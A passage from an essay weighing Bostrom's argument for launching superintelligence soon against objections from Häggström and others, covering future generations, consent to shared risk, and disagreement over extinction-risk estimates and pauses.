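In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Under the simple model, a 50% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of half the population. A critic illustrated the problem with a deal that kills 97% of people now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The model rates this the same as a 97% risk of extinction, but nearly everyone would call the deal monstrous.

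Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, even if the numbers were the same. He also pointed out that the deal gives people very unequal outcomes, although their chances are equal beforehand. One objection to the first reply is that the people who launch a superintelligence would also be acting, so if it killed everyone, they would have caused the deaths, however good their intentions.

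The deal is better than the gamble in one respect, because the surviving 3%, about 250 million people, could have children and rebuild, while nobody could after an extinction. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. People who die every day also leave behind families who mourn them and others who can finish what they began, but nobody would be left to do either if everyone died at once.

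### People who don't exist yet

The most disputed choice in Bostrom's paper is to count only people who are alive now. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that the far future matters.

About 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at that rate, 1.3 trillion people have yet to be born. Each percentage point of extinction risk would then mean 13 billion fewer of them on average, which is more than the number of people alive today. Delaying the technology by a year would allow at most 62 million deaths it could have prevented, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point.

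Not everyone accepts this way of counting. On the deprivation account and most others, a person who is never born doesn't lose a life, and it's reasonable to care more about someone who is dying now. But even a modest concern for future people changes the answer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Someone who cares only about living people would launch after about 9 years, with a 32% risk. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait about 22 years, until the risk was 16%.

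Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more complicated view, and that governments already come closer to it than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true of how governments spend money, but it doesn't follow that their voters would be indifferent to extinction. Häggström objects that the restriction lets Bostrom deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and argues that Bostrom should answer for what he chose to publish first.

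### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

The heart patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient could not justify it by correctly calculating that it would raise the patient's life expectancy. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He also thinks most people would find it ridiculous to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. Telling them that they misunderstand their own interests would be extreme paternalism.

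Individual consent works for an operation because a patient can refuse without stopping others from having theirs. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. If each of the world's 8 billion people could veto the launch, it would never happen. Häggström concedes that requiring unanimity would amount to a complete ban and may be asking too much. He instead asks for a solid majority of the world's population to consent.

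A majority vote is much better than a decision by a few company executives, but it doesn't show that each person consents, as a patient's signature does. In the example of a 50% risk and 20 extra years, only people with fewer than 20 years left would gain life expectancy. In a country with enough old people, they could outvote the young. Voters would also need good information to give informed consent, and experts disagree enormously about the size of the risk. Rights against risk would still protect people who voted no, unless there were sufficient reasons to override those rights.

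A defender of the launch can answer that a ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it. If superintelligence could cure cancer, a dying patient might reasonably ask who gave the healthy the right to refuse it on their behalf. The strength of this answer depends on the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. A ban would allow cancer to kill the patient, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. Anyone who thinks this difference matters will find "you were going to die anyway" no more acceptable from the people launching than from the surgeon.

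Bostrom replied to a similar objection by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that analysing the patient's options is still useful. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is worth asking how people can nudge the timing in a better direction. This is a fair defence of studying the question, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the answer.

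### After both sides accept the comparison

Häggström doesn't deny that the 170,000 daily deaths matter, and he agrees that one should weigh the benefits of superintelligence against its dangers. The dispute is now about what else belongs in the comparison besides natural deaths, and about some facts that nobody knows.

The most important of these is the risk itself, for which there are no death counts. Bostrom's models take it as an input, so people with different estimates can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions. At a 99% risk of extinction, life expectancy after a launch would be 14 years even with the 1,400-year assumption, and the simple model would support Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that nobody should launch. At a 2% risk, the best choice in every row of the table of waiting times would be to launch at once.

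They also disagree about which kinds of delay are available. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early and discrediting later ones, pushing the work into secret or military projects, or becoming a permanent ban. These worries are reasonable, but a plan to hurry now and pause later can also fail. The leading developer can safely pause alone only while its lead lasts. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses his models recommend. If the companies couldn't agree to stop together at that point, the world would have hurried to develop the technology and then been unable to slow down.
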